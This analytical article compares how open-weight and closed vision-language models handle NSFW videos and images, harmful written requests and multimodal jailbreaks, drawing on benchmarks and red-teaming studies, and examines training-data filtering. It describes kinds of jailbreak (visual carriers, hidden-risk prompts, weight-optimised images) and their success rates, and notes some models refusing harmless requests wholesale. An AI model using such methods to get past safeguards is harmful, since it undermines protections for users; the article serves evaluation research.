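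The phrase search may also explain why refusal rates were, surprisingly, higher for harmless videos with hidden NSFW clips than for videos that were NSFW throughout. The researchers replaced 10% to 20% of each of 100 harmless videos with pornography, violence or hate speech. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal rate was 1.5% for the fully NSFW videos and 48% for those with hidden clips. Gemini 1.5 Flash's rate rose from 9.2% to 60%, and the average for the open-weight models rose from 6% to 17%.

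In this test the model was supposed to notice the inserted clip and describe the risk. The list of refusal phrases includes "inappropriate content" and "offensive content", so a model that correctly warned that part of the video showed inappropriate content would have been marked as refusing. The wording of the request may also have affected the results. GPT-4o's rate instead fell from 35% to 23%, and DeepSeek judged all its replies harmless.

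### How Oryx matches Claude without refusing

Oryx1.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Tsinghua University, refused 6.2% of the NSFW videos, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 64.6%. Yet DeepSeek judged 87.7% of each model's replies harmless, because refusals and inoffensive answers both count as harmless.

If there were 65 videos, each model gave 57 harmless replies and 8 harmful ones. At most four of Oryx's harmless replies were refusals, so at least 53 of the 57 were descriptions that DeepSeek rated harmless. Claude refused 42 times. If all those refusals counted as harmless, they made up most of its score, and only 15 of its harmless replies were descriptions.

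Oryx1.5-7B's descriptions were probably harmless more because it failed to recognize what was happening than because it avoided describing it. It correctly identified the danger in only one of 50 videos with subtle dangers. It wasn't cautious in general, either. DeepSeek rated only 56% of its replies to harmful written requests as harmless, against 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Similarly, LLaVA-OneVision-72B refused 1.5% of the NSFW videos and 81.5% of its replies were harmless, but it identified none of the subtle dangers.

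Oryx-34B, a larger relative of Oryx1.5-7B, fits the pattern less well. It too refused few NSFW videos, and 95.4% of its replies were harmless, the same as for Claude 4 Sonnet. But it identified 52% of the subtle dangers, while no closed model identified more than 16%. It may be good at both detecting danger and avoiding harmful replies. However, every video in that test contained a danger, so a model that tends to call any video dangerous would also have scored well. Including safe videos would have shown whether Oryx-34B does this.

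Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each identified 10% of the subtle dangers they were tested on, but Claude refused about five times as many NSFW videos. The gap in refusals therefore doesn't seem to come from a difference in their general ability to notice risk. Pornography is much easier to spot than a subtle danger, and both models may well recognise it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaVA-Video-72B had the lowest harmlessness scores and some of the most toxic wording. If they scored low because they described the videos accurately and in detail, a content moderator might prefer them to Oryx1.5-7B.

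### Harmful requests in writing

Wang and colleagues tested how the models handle harmful text by pairing each of 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of prompts for testing refusals, with a blank video. Only the text showed what the user wanted. The table compares average refusal rates on this task with those on the video tasks, calculated from each model's published results.

| Task | Claude and GPT-4o (3 models) | Gemini 1.5 (2 models) | Open-weight (17 models) |
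|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW videos | 58% | 5% | 6% |
| Harmless videos with NSFW clips inserted | 63% | 54% | 17% |
| Harmful requests in writing | 93% | 89% | 64% |

The open-weight models refused ten times as often when the harm was in the wording of the request. Gemini's refusal rate rose even more steeply, which shows that its low rate on NSFW videos doesn't come from a general lack of safety tuning. The results fit two explanations, which the test can't distinguish. Most models may have learned to refuse mainly from written requests, and "describe this video" contains nothing objectionable. Or developers may have considered it acceptable to describe an NSFW video but not to help with a crime.

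Open-weight models still refused fewer written requests than closed ones, largely because of the weaker open-weight models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 92% of them, the same as GPT-4o and one point more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Video-ChatGPT-7B refused only 39%, Oryx1.5-7B 43% and ShareGPT4Video-8B 44%.

DeepSeek's judgments show a similar pattern, with 99.8% of the closed models' replies judged harmless and 75% of the open-weight models'. For some models, though, the two measures differ widely. LLaVA-OneVision-72B used a refusal phrase in 74% of its replies, but DeepSeek judged only 23% harmless. At least 51 of its 100 replies therefore contained both a refusal phrase and something DeepSeek considered harmful. Either the model often apologised and then complied, or one of the two measures was badly wrong. VideoLLaMA3-7B showed the opposite pattern, refusing in 50% of its replies while 97% were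 judged harmless. Nearly half of its replies were judged harmless without containing a refusal, perhaps because the model misunderstood the request.

MultiTrust-X offers a second comparison, based on 291 questions that invite the model to endorse a stereotype. Zhang and colleagues report that the models refused 93.8% of these on average, even with a suggestive picture attached. If that average covers all 30 models, the 23 open-weight ones must have refused at least 91.9% on average, because the 7 closed ones can't have refused more than 100%. In that case, open and closed models differed little on these blatantly prejudiced questions. The models varied more when asked whether they agreed with a stereotype, particularly one about age.

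Larger models weren't reliably better at refusing. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has about ten times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it refused 85% of the written requests and three of the NSFW videos, while the smaller model refused 92% of the requests and nine of the videos. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that Alibaba could close the gap just by making its models larger.

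### Continuing toxic text

People also get models to write toxic text by giving them the start of a hateful or obscene passage to continue. Wang and colleagues tested this with the 80 most toxic prompts from eight categories of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings from the web. Each model received every prompt three times, once with a blank video, once with an unrelated video and once with a video that matched the text. The published scores average the refusal rate, the harmlessness of the wording and DeepSeek's judgment, so a higher score means a safer result but not necessarily more refusals.

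| Models | Blank video | Unrelated video | Matching video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (average of 5) | 76 | 82 | 79 |
| Open-weight (average of 16) | 69 | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 93 | 81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57 | 57 | 66 |
| LongVA-7B | 87 | 88 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 | 91 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75 | 78 | 35 |

With a blank video, the average scores of closed and open-weight models were only seven points apart, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored highest of all. With a matching video, the gap grew to 22 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that relevant videos make harmful output more likely. This is true of most of the open-weight models, especially Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose score fell by more than half, but not of the closed models as a group. GPT-4o did slightly worse with a matching video than with a blank one, while both Claude models and both Gemini models did better.

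So at least some of the gap appears only when the visuals match the text. Because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 85% of the HarmBench requests with a blank video, a text-only test would have made it look much safer than it was with a matching video.

LongVA-7B is an exception. It averaged 86.8 over the three conditions, slightly above GPT-4o's 86.3, and a matching video made almost no difference to its score. InternVL2.5-78B, the largest open-weight model in the study, may be another. On a combined score for NSFW videos, written requests and toxic continuations, it came third of the 23 models with 83.0, behind the two Claude models. GPT-4o came fourth with 81.8, but its three task scores average 84.1, which would put it ahead of InternVL. The tables for the individual tasks leave InternVL out, so it's impossible to tell how many of the NSFW videos it refused.

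### Jailbreak prompts in the same study

Wang and colleagues also tried four published jailbreak methods on the models. Two were image methods that they adapted to video, and the other two, VideoJail and VideoJail-Pro, were designed for video. The main results give averages over all four methods for six of the models.

| Model | Weights | Jailbreak prompts refused | Replies judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
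| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 78.8% | 97.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Closed | 58.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 57.1% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Open | 41.1% | 72.7% |
| Oryx1.5-7B | Open | 36.7% | 67.8% |
| LongVA-7B | Open | 26.8% | 55.1% |

The closed models did better on jailbreak prompts, but by a smaller margin than on NSFW videos. Claude 4 Sonnet refused 12 times as many NSFW videos as Oryx1.5-7B, but only 1.6 times as many jailbreak prompts. It also did worse on jailbreak prompts than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mainly because of the VideoJail-Pro method. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 51 against that method and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 94, on a scale that again averages refusals, wording and DeepSeek's judgment.

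The gap between closed and open-weight models depended heavily on the video method. Against VideoJail, the closed models averaged 82 and the open-weight models 50. Against VideoJail-Pro, both groups averaged 61, and MiniCPM-V-2.6 scored 77, well above GPT-4o's 55. Some open-weight models may have resisted VideoJail-Pro only because they couldn't understand the request in the video.

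## Resistance to jailbreak prompts

A model that refuses a plain request may still comply when someone disguises the request or puts it in a picture. Open-weight models usually comply more often than closed ones. The size of the difference depends heavily on the method, both with still pictures and in the video test by Wang and colleagues.

### Kinds of multimodal jailbreak

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, sort 13 published methods into five kinds:

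- Optimised images contain small distortions that the attacker calculates from the model's weights.
- Jointly optimised prompts use the weights to adjust the picture and the text together.
- Visual carriers put the harmful request, or a harmful subject, into the picture instead of the text.
- Out-of-distribution prompts present the request in an unusual form that the safety tuning didn't cover.
- Hidden-risk prompts disguise the user's intent, for example by dividing it between the picture and the text.

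Optimised images and jointly optimised prompts require access to the weights, so attackers can tailor them to an open-weight model but not to a closed one. They can, however, optimise an image on an open model and try it on a closed one. In *REVAL*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of transfer on 24 open and 2 closed models, using images distorted to make the models answer ordinary questions wrongly. They calculated the distortions on InstructBLIP, an open-weight model. The accuracy of InternLM-XComposer, which has the same type of image encoder, fell by 41 points. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost only about two points each, but open models with other encoders didn't lose much more. An attacker seems to gain most from having the weights of the target or a closely related model. Images distorted to defeat refusals might transfer better or worse than these did.

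Jia and colleagues tested 10 open and 8 closed models, including Qwen3-VL and GPT-5, and found that models differ significantly in which kinds of jailbreak they resist. A ranking based on one kind may therefore not hold for another. They also replaced the attack success rate (ASR) with three ratings: how much harm the response could do, whether it does what the user wanted, and how detailed it is. A vague paragraph about fraud and a usable plan for committing it might both count as successes under ASR but would get very different ratings for detail. GPT-4o wrote most of the prompts, and other models such as DeepSeek-Chat filled in when its output was unsatisfactory, so the prompts may be tamer or more uniform than those of human attackers.

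The comparisons below exclude attacks that require access to the weights, a risk that open-weight models face more directly than closed ones.

### Plain images and jailbreaks on the same models

*REVAL* tested 26 models from 2023 and 2024 with both plain NSFW pictures and jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues (not the *MultiTrust* team) asked the models to describe 2,157 pictures of pornography, bloodshed and protests. They also gave them two existing sets of visual-carrier jailbreak prompts. The 1,680 prompts from MM-SafetyBench combine a harmful request with a related picture. The 500 from FigStep have the harmful request written inside the picture.

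The score for plain images is $100 \times (1 - t)$, where $t$ is the average toxicity of the model's replies on a scale from 0 to 1. The jailbreak score is 100 minus the average of the two ASRs. For both, a higher score means a safer model. The table shows eight of the models and the share of pornographic pictures each refused to describe.

| Model | Weights | Pornographic images refused | Plain-image score | Jailbreak score |
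|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 92.9% | 92.4 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 64.2% | 91.5 | 60.5 |
| GLM-4V-9B | Open | 14.8% | 89.0 | 53.1 |
| Phi-3-Vision | Open | 94.9% | 94.4 | 45.8 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | Open | 22.6% | 90.1 | 38.7 |
| Yi-VL | Open | 27.7% | 89.0 | 30.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Open | 0% | 83.5 | 28.3 |
| BLIP2-Flan-T5-XL | Open | 0% | 65.6 | 11.1 |

(Yi-VL's plain-image score is a calculation from its toxicity on the three types of picture.)

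The average gap between open and closed models was 14 points on plain images and 35 on jailbreaks. The 24 open models averaged 78 on plain images and 29 on jailbreaks, while the two closed models averaged 92 and 63. Phi-3-Vision scored higher than GPT-4o on plain images, and MiniCPM, GLM-4V and Yi-VL scored within four points of GPT-4o. All four scored lower than GPT-4o on jailbreaks, GLM-4V by 13 points and Yi-VL by 36.

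However, the plain-image score exaggerates how similar the models were because it measures the wording of the replies. Only Phi-3-Vision matched the closed models by refusing. GLM-4V described most of the pornographic pictures, but in fairly inoffensive language. Of the 24 open models, 17 refused none of these pictures.

Refusals also depended on the type of picture. GPT-4o refused only 5% of the bloody pictures, while Phi-3-Vision refused 76%. Some of the refusal rates for protest pictures look doubtful. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 model supposedly refused 19% of the protest pictures but no pornography, which is hard to explain. Some of those responses may have been wrongly counted as refusals.

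Phi-3-Vision is the clearest example of a model that reliably refuses plain NSFW images but is still easy to attack. But the separate attack success rates show that its low jailbreak score comes entirely from FigStep.

| Model | Weights | ASR, MM-SafetyBench | ASR, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 24.2% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 22.4% | 56.6% |
| Phi-3-Vision | Open | 22.5% | 86.0% |
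| GLM-4V-9B | Open | 38.3% | 55.4% |
| Yi-VL | Open | 40.6% | 98.8% |
| Average of 24 models | Open | 50.6% | 92.3% |

Phi-3-Vision matched both closed models on MM-SafetyBench, but FigStep succeeded against it about twice as often as against GPT-4o. GLM-4V resisted FigStep as well as Gemini did but was clearly worse on MM-SafetyBench. Developers can evidently train an open-weight model to resist either type of attack about as well as a closed model, but none of the 24 open models resisted both that well.

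The jailbreak score gives the two collections equal weight, although MM-SafetyBench is more than three times as large as the other. If every prompt counted equally, GPT-4o would score 71, Phi-3-Vision 63 and GLM-4V 58. The closed models would still lead, but Phi-3-Vision would replace GLM-4V as the most resistant open model and would trail GPT-4o by 8 points instead of 20.

Some of the less capable models have misleading scores. MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B gave harmful responses to 31% of the MM-SafetyBench prompts, a lower rate than GLM-4V's. But it did little better than guessing on *REVAL*'s perception tests, so it may have resisted the attacks by failing to understand them. BLIP2-OPT-7B was about as bad at perception, yet FigStep reportedly worked on it for all 500 prompts. Such a weak model is unlikely to have written something harmful every time. The scoring may have counted any reply that wasn't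 a refusal as a success, which would make the oldest open models look more vulnerable than they are.

### Toxic and sexual requests under attack

The average ASR covers many requests unrelated to toxic or NSFW material. *REVAL* also reports the ASR by topic, with both collections of jailbreaks combined.

| Topic of the request | Closed (average of 2) | Open (average of 24) | GLM-4V-9B | Phi-3-Vision |
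|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 14% | 68% | 30% | 49% |
| Adult content | 22% | 73% | 44% | 53% |
| Health consultation | 53% | 70% | 48% | 49% |
| Financial advice | 73% | 86% | 73% | 76% |

The gap between open-weight and closed models is about 50 points for hate speech and adult content, but only 17 for health and 13 for finance. GLM-4V and Phi-3-Vision gave slightly fewer objectionable answers about health than the closed models did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that financial requests are subtle and that models have trouble recognising them as harmful. Alternatively, OpenAI and Google may allow their models to discuss finance and health, in which case the benchmark counts permitted answers as successful attacks. Either way, the overall jailbreak score understates the closed models' lead on hate speech and adult content.

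The figures for adult content also make the contrast in Phi-3-Vision's behaviour more convincing, because the subject stays roughly the same. The model refused to describe 95% of the pornographic pictures, but jailbreaks requesting adult content succeeded 53% of the time. GPT-4o refused nearly as many of the pictures, and these jailbreaks succeeded against it 27% of the time.

### The same prompts on two generations of models

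In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) had people attack the models and judge the answers. The researchers work at Appen, which supplies data and human evaluation for AI. They recruited 26 red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave to expose its weaknesses) to write 726 prompts. Half included a picture, and each of these had a text-only counterpart using the same strategy. The requests concerned illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, so the results are about jailbreaks in general, not NSFW material specifically.

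In May and June 2025, the researchers sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. Without knowing which model had written each response, 17 people rated the 2,904 responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), producing 47,408 ratings. In a second round, the researchers sent the same prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni, and 12 people gave another 34,848 ratings, for a total of 82,256.

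Only the two Pixtral models definitely had downloadable weights. Alibaba offered Qwen VL Plus as a hosted service, and Jia and colleagues likewise class the later Qwen3-VL-Plus as closed. Alibaba has published the weights of some Omni models but not others, and "Qwen Omni" could refer to either kind. The study therefore mostly compares one open-weight developer, Mistral, with two or three closed ones. The team used every model through a hosted endpoint, where hidden filters may have affected the answers.

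Ford and colleagues define the ASR in the usual way, by counting prompts, but their published rates match the share of individual ratings above 1. That share includes ratings of "mildly harmful", defined as having negligible impact. The table shows this rate beside a stricter one, calculated from the published counts, that includes only ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse. The last column shows the share of ratings that marked the response as a flat refusal.

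| Model | Weights | Any harm | Moderate harm or worse | Flat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 19% | 15% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 27% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 11% | 6% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 19% | 8% | 1.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Closed | 39% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen Omni | Unclear | 34% | 27% | 40% |
| Pixtral 12B | Open | 62% | 53% | 2% |
| Pixtral Large | Open | 55% | 43% | 0.8% |

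The Pixtral models were the most vulnerable on both measures in both rounds. Raters judged 38% of Pixtral 12B's responses very or extremely harmful, compared with 9% of GPT-4o's and 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The closed models also differed greatly. Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus gave harmful answers about twice as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Whether newer closed models are easier to attack

The usual ASR rose by about eight points for both GPT and Claude. For GPT, however, the stricter measure, which counts only ratings of moderate harm or worse, fell from 15% to 13%, and ratings of "very harmful" or "extremely harmful" fell from 9% to 5%. GPT's increase came entirely from "mildly harmful" ratings, which grew from 4% to 14%. Raters disagreed most often about whether a response was mildly harmful or not harmful at all. The second round also had fewer raters, and a slightly stricter group could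 have produced some of the increase.

Claude's increase persists on the stricter measure, though it is smaller. Claude 4 Sonnet also did worse than its predecessor against Wang and colleagues' video jailbreaks. Two tests with different prompts therefore suggest that Anthropic's newer models are somewhat less resistant than its older ones, though Claude remained the safest family in the Appen study.

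The change in refusals was much larger than the change in harm. GPT-4o flatly refused most of the prompts and GPT-5 almost none, yet raters judged 73% of GPT-5's responses completely harmless. The second group of raters marked 40% of Qwen Omni's responses as flat refusals, so they hadn't simply stopped using that label. GPT-5 evidently avoided harmful answers in other ways, and a benchmark that counted only flat refusals would have made it look almost completely unsafe.

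These figures also contradict the team's explanation for Claude's low ASR. Ford and colleagues mention Claude's higher rate of default refusals, and the account of the second round attributes Claude's safety to the highest refusal rate in both rounds. By the published counts, GPT-4o refused most often in the first round and Qwen Omni in the second. Most of Claude's answers were harmless but not flat refusals. Pixtral 12B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar refusal rates of 1% to 2%, but their rates of moderate or worse harm were 53% and 8%, respectively.

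### Pictures compared with text

The average attack success rate (ASR) was 31% for prompts with a picture and 35% for text alone, although Ford and colleagues had expected pictures to make the attacks more effective. The rates differed greatly between models.

| Model | With a picture | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
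| Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% |
| Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |

The rise in GPT's ASR came entirely from prompts with pictures, and its ASR for text fell slightly. In a statistical model fitted to the ratings, GPT-4o had an 83% probability of flatly refusing a prompt with a picture and a 40% probability of flatly refusing one without. GPT-4o apparently refused image prompts almost indiscriminately, which explains some of its low ASR. When GPT-5 stopped doing this, its ASR for pictures rose to about the same level as for text.

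Of these 363 pictures, 211 were harmless pictures with a harmful text, 89 had text embedded in them, and only 63 were harmful pictures with a harmless text. Ford and colleagues found no significant difference in success between the three types. In *REVAL*, by contrast, FigStep's written requests worked much more often than MM-SafetyBench's combinations. How someone puts text into a picture may matter more than whether the picture contains any.

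The account of the second round has inconsistencies that affect how these results look. Its main text gives GPT-4o's ASR as 6.7% with pictures and 4.3% without, while its appendix gives 9% and 30%, close to the first round's published 8% and 30%. The 6.7% appears in Ford and colleagues' appendix as a statistical estimate for both types of prompt together, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong place. The same mistake would explain an ASR of 72% for Pixtral 12B with pictures and below 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the 4.3% has no obvious source.

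The main text also says that text-only prompts were more harmful for every model in the first round, which is wrong for Qwen VL Plus. The stated changes between generations match the appendix, but the appendix lists an overall ASR of 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the rating counts and the first-round paper both give 11%. Claude's ASR therefore rose by about eight points, not the stated ten.

### Is the gap closing?

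Comparing old benchmarks with new ones can be misleading because the choice of test can change the result more than the choice of model. GPT-4o's attack success rate was 8% on Appen's image prompts, 24% on MM-SafetyBench and 44% on FigStep. Even allowing for different versions of GPT-4o and different judges, that 36-point range is as large as the average gap between open and closed models in *REVAL*. A newer benchmark could show a smaller gap only because it contains attacks that closed models handle badly.

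The 19 open models from 2023 tested in *REVAL* have an average jailbreak score of 26. The five from 2024 average 39, with GLM-4V and Phi-3-Vision well above that. Open-weight models therefore seem to have improved, although the best of them still trailed Gemini by 7 points and GPT-4o by 13. The improvement may be larger than the difference in averages if some older models resisted attacks only because they couldn't understand them.

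The Appen study used the same prompts in both rounds, but the models changed. Pixtral's ASR was 47 points higher than the average for GPT and Claude in the first round and 32 points higher in the second. About half of this change came from Pixtral improving and half from higher rates for GPT and Claude. On the stricter measure, the gap shrank from 43 points to 33, entirely because Pixtral improved. GPT and Claude averaged 10.5% in both rounds, as GPT's decrease offset Claude's increase.

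The comparison isn't completely fair, even with fixed prompts. In the first round, red teamers could revise a prompt and try again after a model refused, so they may have partly adapted the prompts to the four older models. Nobody had adapted them to the newer models, which should have made those models look safer, but Claude still got worse. A determined attacker who tailored prompts to the newer models would probably have had more success with all of them.

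The larger problem is that the two Pixtral models are essentially the same generation. Mistral released them within a few months of each other in 2024, and the main difference is that Pixtral Large has about ten times as many parameters. The second round therefore compared closed models from August and September 2025 with an open-weight model that was nearly a year older. The results show that Mistral's larger model was harder to attack than its smaller one, but not whether open-weight developers caught up during 2025.

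## What training data is filtered and what is left in

Developers influence how a model handles NSFW material by removing harmful material before pretraining and by adding examples that teach the model to refuse. Removing explicit pictures limits what the model learns about them, while refusal examples teach it how to respond when given one. Wang and colleagues thought closed developers' better training data explained part of the gap in refusals, though they couldn't inspect that data. Removal could be the main cause of the gap only if closed developers filter more than open ones and models trained on cleaner data refuse more often. There is little evidence for the first, and several experiments contradict the second.

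### A filter step by step

A developer usually starts with a huge collection of pictures and captions from the web. A thorough filter has four steps, though their order varies.

Developers can use hash matching to find known abuse images in their data. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so developers can find copies without anyone having to look at them. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so it also finds altered copies. But hash matching can't find a picture that nobody has reported yet. Developers can also block whole websites. *Command A* (2025) describes a language model whose developers removed web domains known for child exploitation or sexual content, then ran a classifier on the rest.

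Removing known child abuse images from the training data isn't enough to prevent image-generating models from producing new ones. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) notes that a model trained on both images of children and adult sexual content may combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse images. VLMs that answer only in text don't pose this risk in the same form.

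In the second step, an NSFW classifier scores every picture, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. For *DataComp* (2023), a large public collection of captioned web images, researchers trained a classifier that correctly classified 97.4% of the pictures in a held-out test. To choose a threshold, they compared its scores with the results of Google's explicit-content detector on 40,000 random pictures.

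Most web pictures are harmless, so even a classifier with 97.4% accuracy mislabels many harmless ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 pictures, of which 20,000 are explicit, and the classifier is 97.4% accurate on both kinds at a threshold of 0.5. It would mislabel 25,480 harmless pictures as explicit and miss 520 explicit ones.

| Threshold | Explicit pictures removed | Explicit pictures missed | Harmless pictures lost |
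|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (lenient) | 17,000 | 3,000 | 1,960 |
| 0.5 | 19,480 | 520 | 25,480 |
| 0.1 (strict) | 19,900 | 100 | 117,600 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the developer discards more harmless pictures than explicit ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 removes another 420 explicit pictures but also another 92,120 harmless ones, or about 219 for each extra explicit picture. Many of the harmless pictures lost would be medical photographs, paintings of nudes or photographs of people on beaches, which a model needs to learn how such pictures differ from pornography.

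The third step is to filter the captions, since a racist caption can accompany a harmless photograph. *DataComp* used Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments, with a strict threshold of 0.1. It reports that Detoxify had trouble with multilingual text, acronyms and innuendo.

Deduplication, the fourth step, removes repeated pictures. It doesn't target NSFW content, but if an explicit picture gets through the filter, deduplication keeps the model from training on it hundreds of times. *GPIC* (2026) removed groups of pictures from its image collection if their similarity score was at least 0.9625. Between 0.9 and 0.9625, it removed only groups of five or more. *Granite Vision* (2025), which describes an open VLM, used a stricter test for duplicates and removed a record only if its text was identical to another's and their pictures matched.

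Some developers also have people check the filtered data. For the caption dataset in *CapRL* (2025), annotators inspected samples, and filtering stopped once the proportion of unsafe pictures was "negligible". The follow-up, *CapRL++* (2026), describes a similar process that left 3 million web images. Neither description gives a figure for "negligible". In the invented example, a threshold of 0.5 leaves 520 explicit pictures among about 955,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

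### What developers disclose

Google is about equally vague about the filters for its closed and open models. It applied safety filtering "for our strictest policies" to the pretraining data for the closed models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google's policies cover topics including child abuse, sexually explicit content and hate speech, but the description doesn't specify which policies are the strictest. If only the child abuse policy counts as one of the strictest, legal pornography may have stayed in the data.

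*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the pretraining data for Google's open models to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Google also removed examples with unsafe or toxic answers from the data used in later training. "Utterances" suggests text, and the report doesn't separately describe how Google filtered images. Google reports that Gemma 4 rarely broke its content policies when given images, even without external safety filters. But Google tested the model after both data filtering and safety tuning, so the result doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

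Other open-weight developers vary in how much they disclose:

- Alibaba filtered the questions and answers it used to fine-tune Qwen3-VL. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* names "ethical integrity" as one of the criteria, alongside quality and reliability. The filter for questions removed those whose answers were hard to verify, which has little to do with NSFW content.
- Granite Vision's developers are more specific about pictures. They used NSFW detectors to remove child abuse material, and they blurred faces. Since an NSFW detector would also flag legal pornography, they may have removed that as well, but their description mentions only abuse material.

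*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states more directly than most reports that the model's developers filtered NSFW content from the whole pretraining corpus, but it does not name a classifier or give a threshold for the filter.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much of it there was or how they checked that the filter worked. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and identified eight different strategies for removing harmful text.

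A developer that doesn't mention an NSFW filter may still have used one. Many countries legally require developers to remove abuse images, and a company may see no reason to describe this in a technical report. The public record therefore can't show whether closed developers filter more than open ones.

Meta is one of the few developers to say openly that it filtered less. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023) notes that Meta chose not to comprehensively remove unsafe content from Llama 2's pretraining data. Of the two VLMs in MultiTrust-X built on Llama 2, one refused none of the NSFW pictures, but the other refused about a third, so lightly filtered text evidently didn't prevent that model from learning to refuse.

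### What audits found in public data

LAION-5B is a public list of more than five billion web images with their captions, and many developers of open models have used it. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it linked to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, took it offline and, in August 2024, released a version without the known links. Those links were a tiny fraction of the list, so removing them would have barely changed how much legal pornography models were trained on.

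LAION-400M, an older and smaller LAION list, also contained enough unsafe pictures to serve as a source of them. *SafeVision* (2025) trained an image filter on examples from ten unsafe categories, which it found by searching the list with a classifier. It kept a picture only if four open-weight VLMs all placed it in the category being searched for. This shows that developers who train on such lists need their own filter, though it doesn't measure what share of the list was unsafe.

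Quality filters can leave toxic or NSFW material in the training data. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) lists LAION among the public sources of captioned images for an open VLM. The model's developers kept pairs whose image and caption matched closely, for example with a similarity score above 0.9. A pornographic image with an accurate caption would pass that test, so removing it would require a separate safety filter.

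Harmful examples also get into visual instruction tuning data, which developers often generate with language models. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) ran a safety classifier over LLaVA-v1.5's training data. The classifier flagged 247 examples, including explicit sexual material, insults aimed at religions and jailbreak prompts. The researchers expected that it had missed others.

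They then retrained LLaVA without the flagged examples and used text-only prompts to compare the new model with the original and with Vicuna, LLaVA's text-only backbone. The table shows the share of unsafe requests that each model answered.

| Test and model size | Backbone alone | Original LLaVA | Cleaned LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, 7B | 9.5% | 26.5% | 22.5% |
| Plain requests, 13B | 5.5% | 10.0% | 6.5% |
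| With a jailbreak phrase, 7B | 69.4% | 78.3% | 73.3% |
| With a jailbreak phrase, 13B | 49.8% | 74.2% | 63.5% |

Cleaning the data helped in every row, but it reversed only part of the increase, from 24% in the first row to 78% in the second, where the 78% amounts to seven requests out of 200. The flagged examples had a greater effect when the researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional weights. With LoRA, cleaning reduced the share of plain unsafe requests that the smaller model answered from 31% to 21.5%.

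The cleaned models also refused more harmless requests. On a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, the smaller LLaVA answered 91% before its training data was cleaned and 83% after. So cleaner data did produce more refusals in this case, some of them unwanted. But Zong and colleagues had removed examples of a model complying with harmful requests, which is different from removing explicit pictures from pretraining data.

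### Does cleaner pretraining data produce more refusals?

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining*, using text models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained models on different mixtures. They then safety-tuned all the models and fine-tuned them on school mathematics to see which would keep their refusals, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after the mathematics fine-tuning. Each of the last three rows adds to the row before.

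| Pretraining data | ASR |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of mildly harmful text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals of requests based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text didn't lead to more refusals on its own, and it made the model slightly easier to attack. Adding material made the model much harder to attack. Maini and colleagues think a model that had never seen harmful text couldn't learn how to respond to it. They also warn that training on only the safest text risks losing factual knowledge, so that text may have been too narrow.

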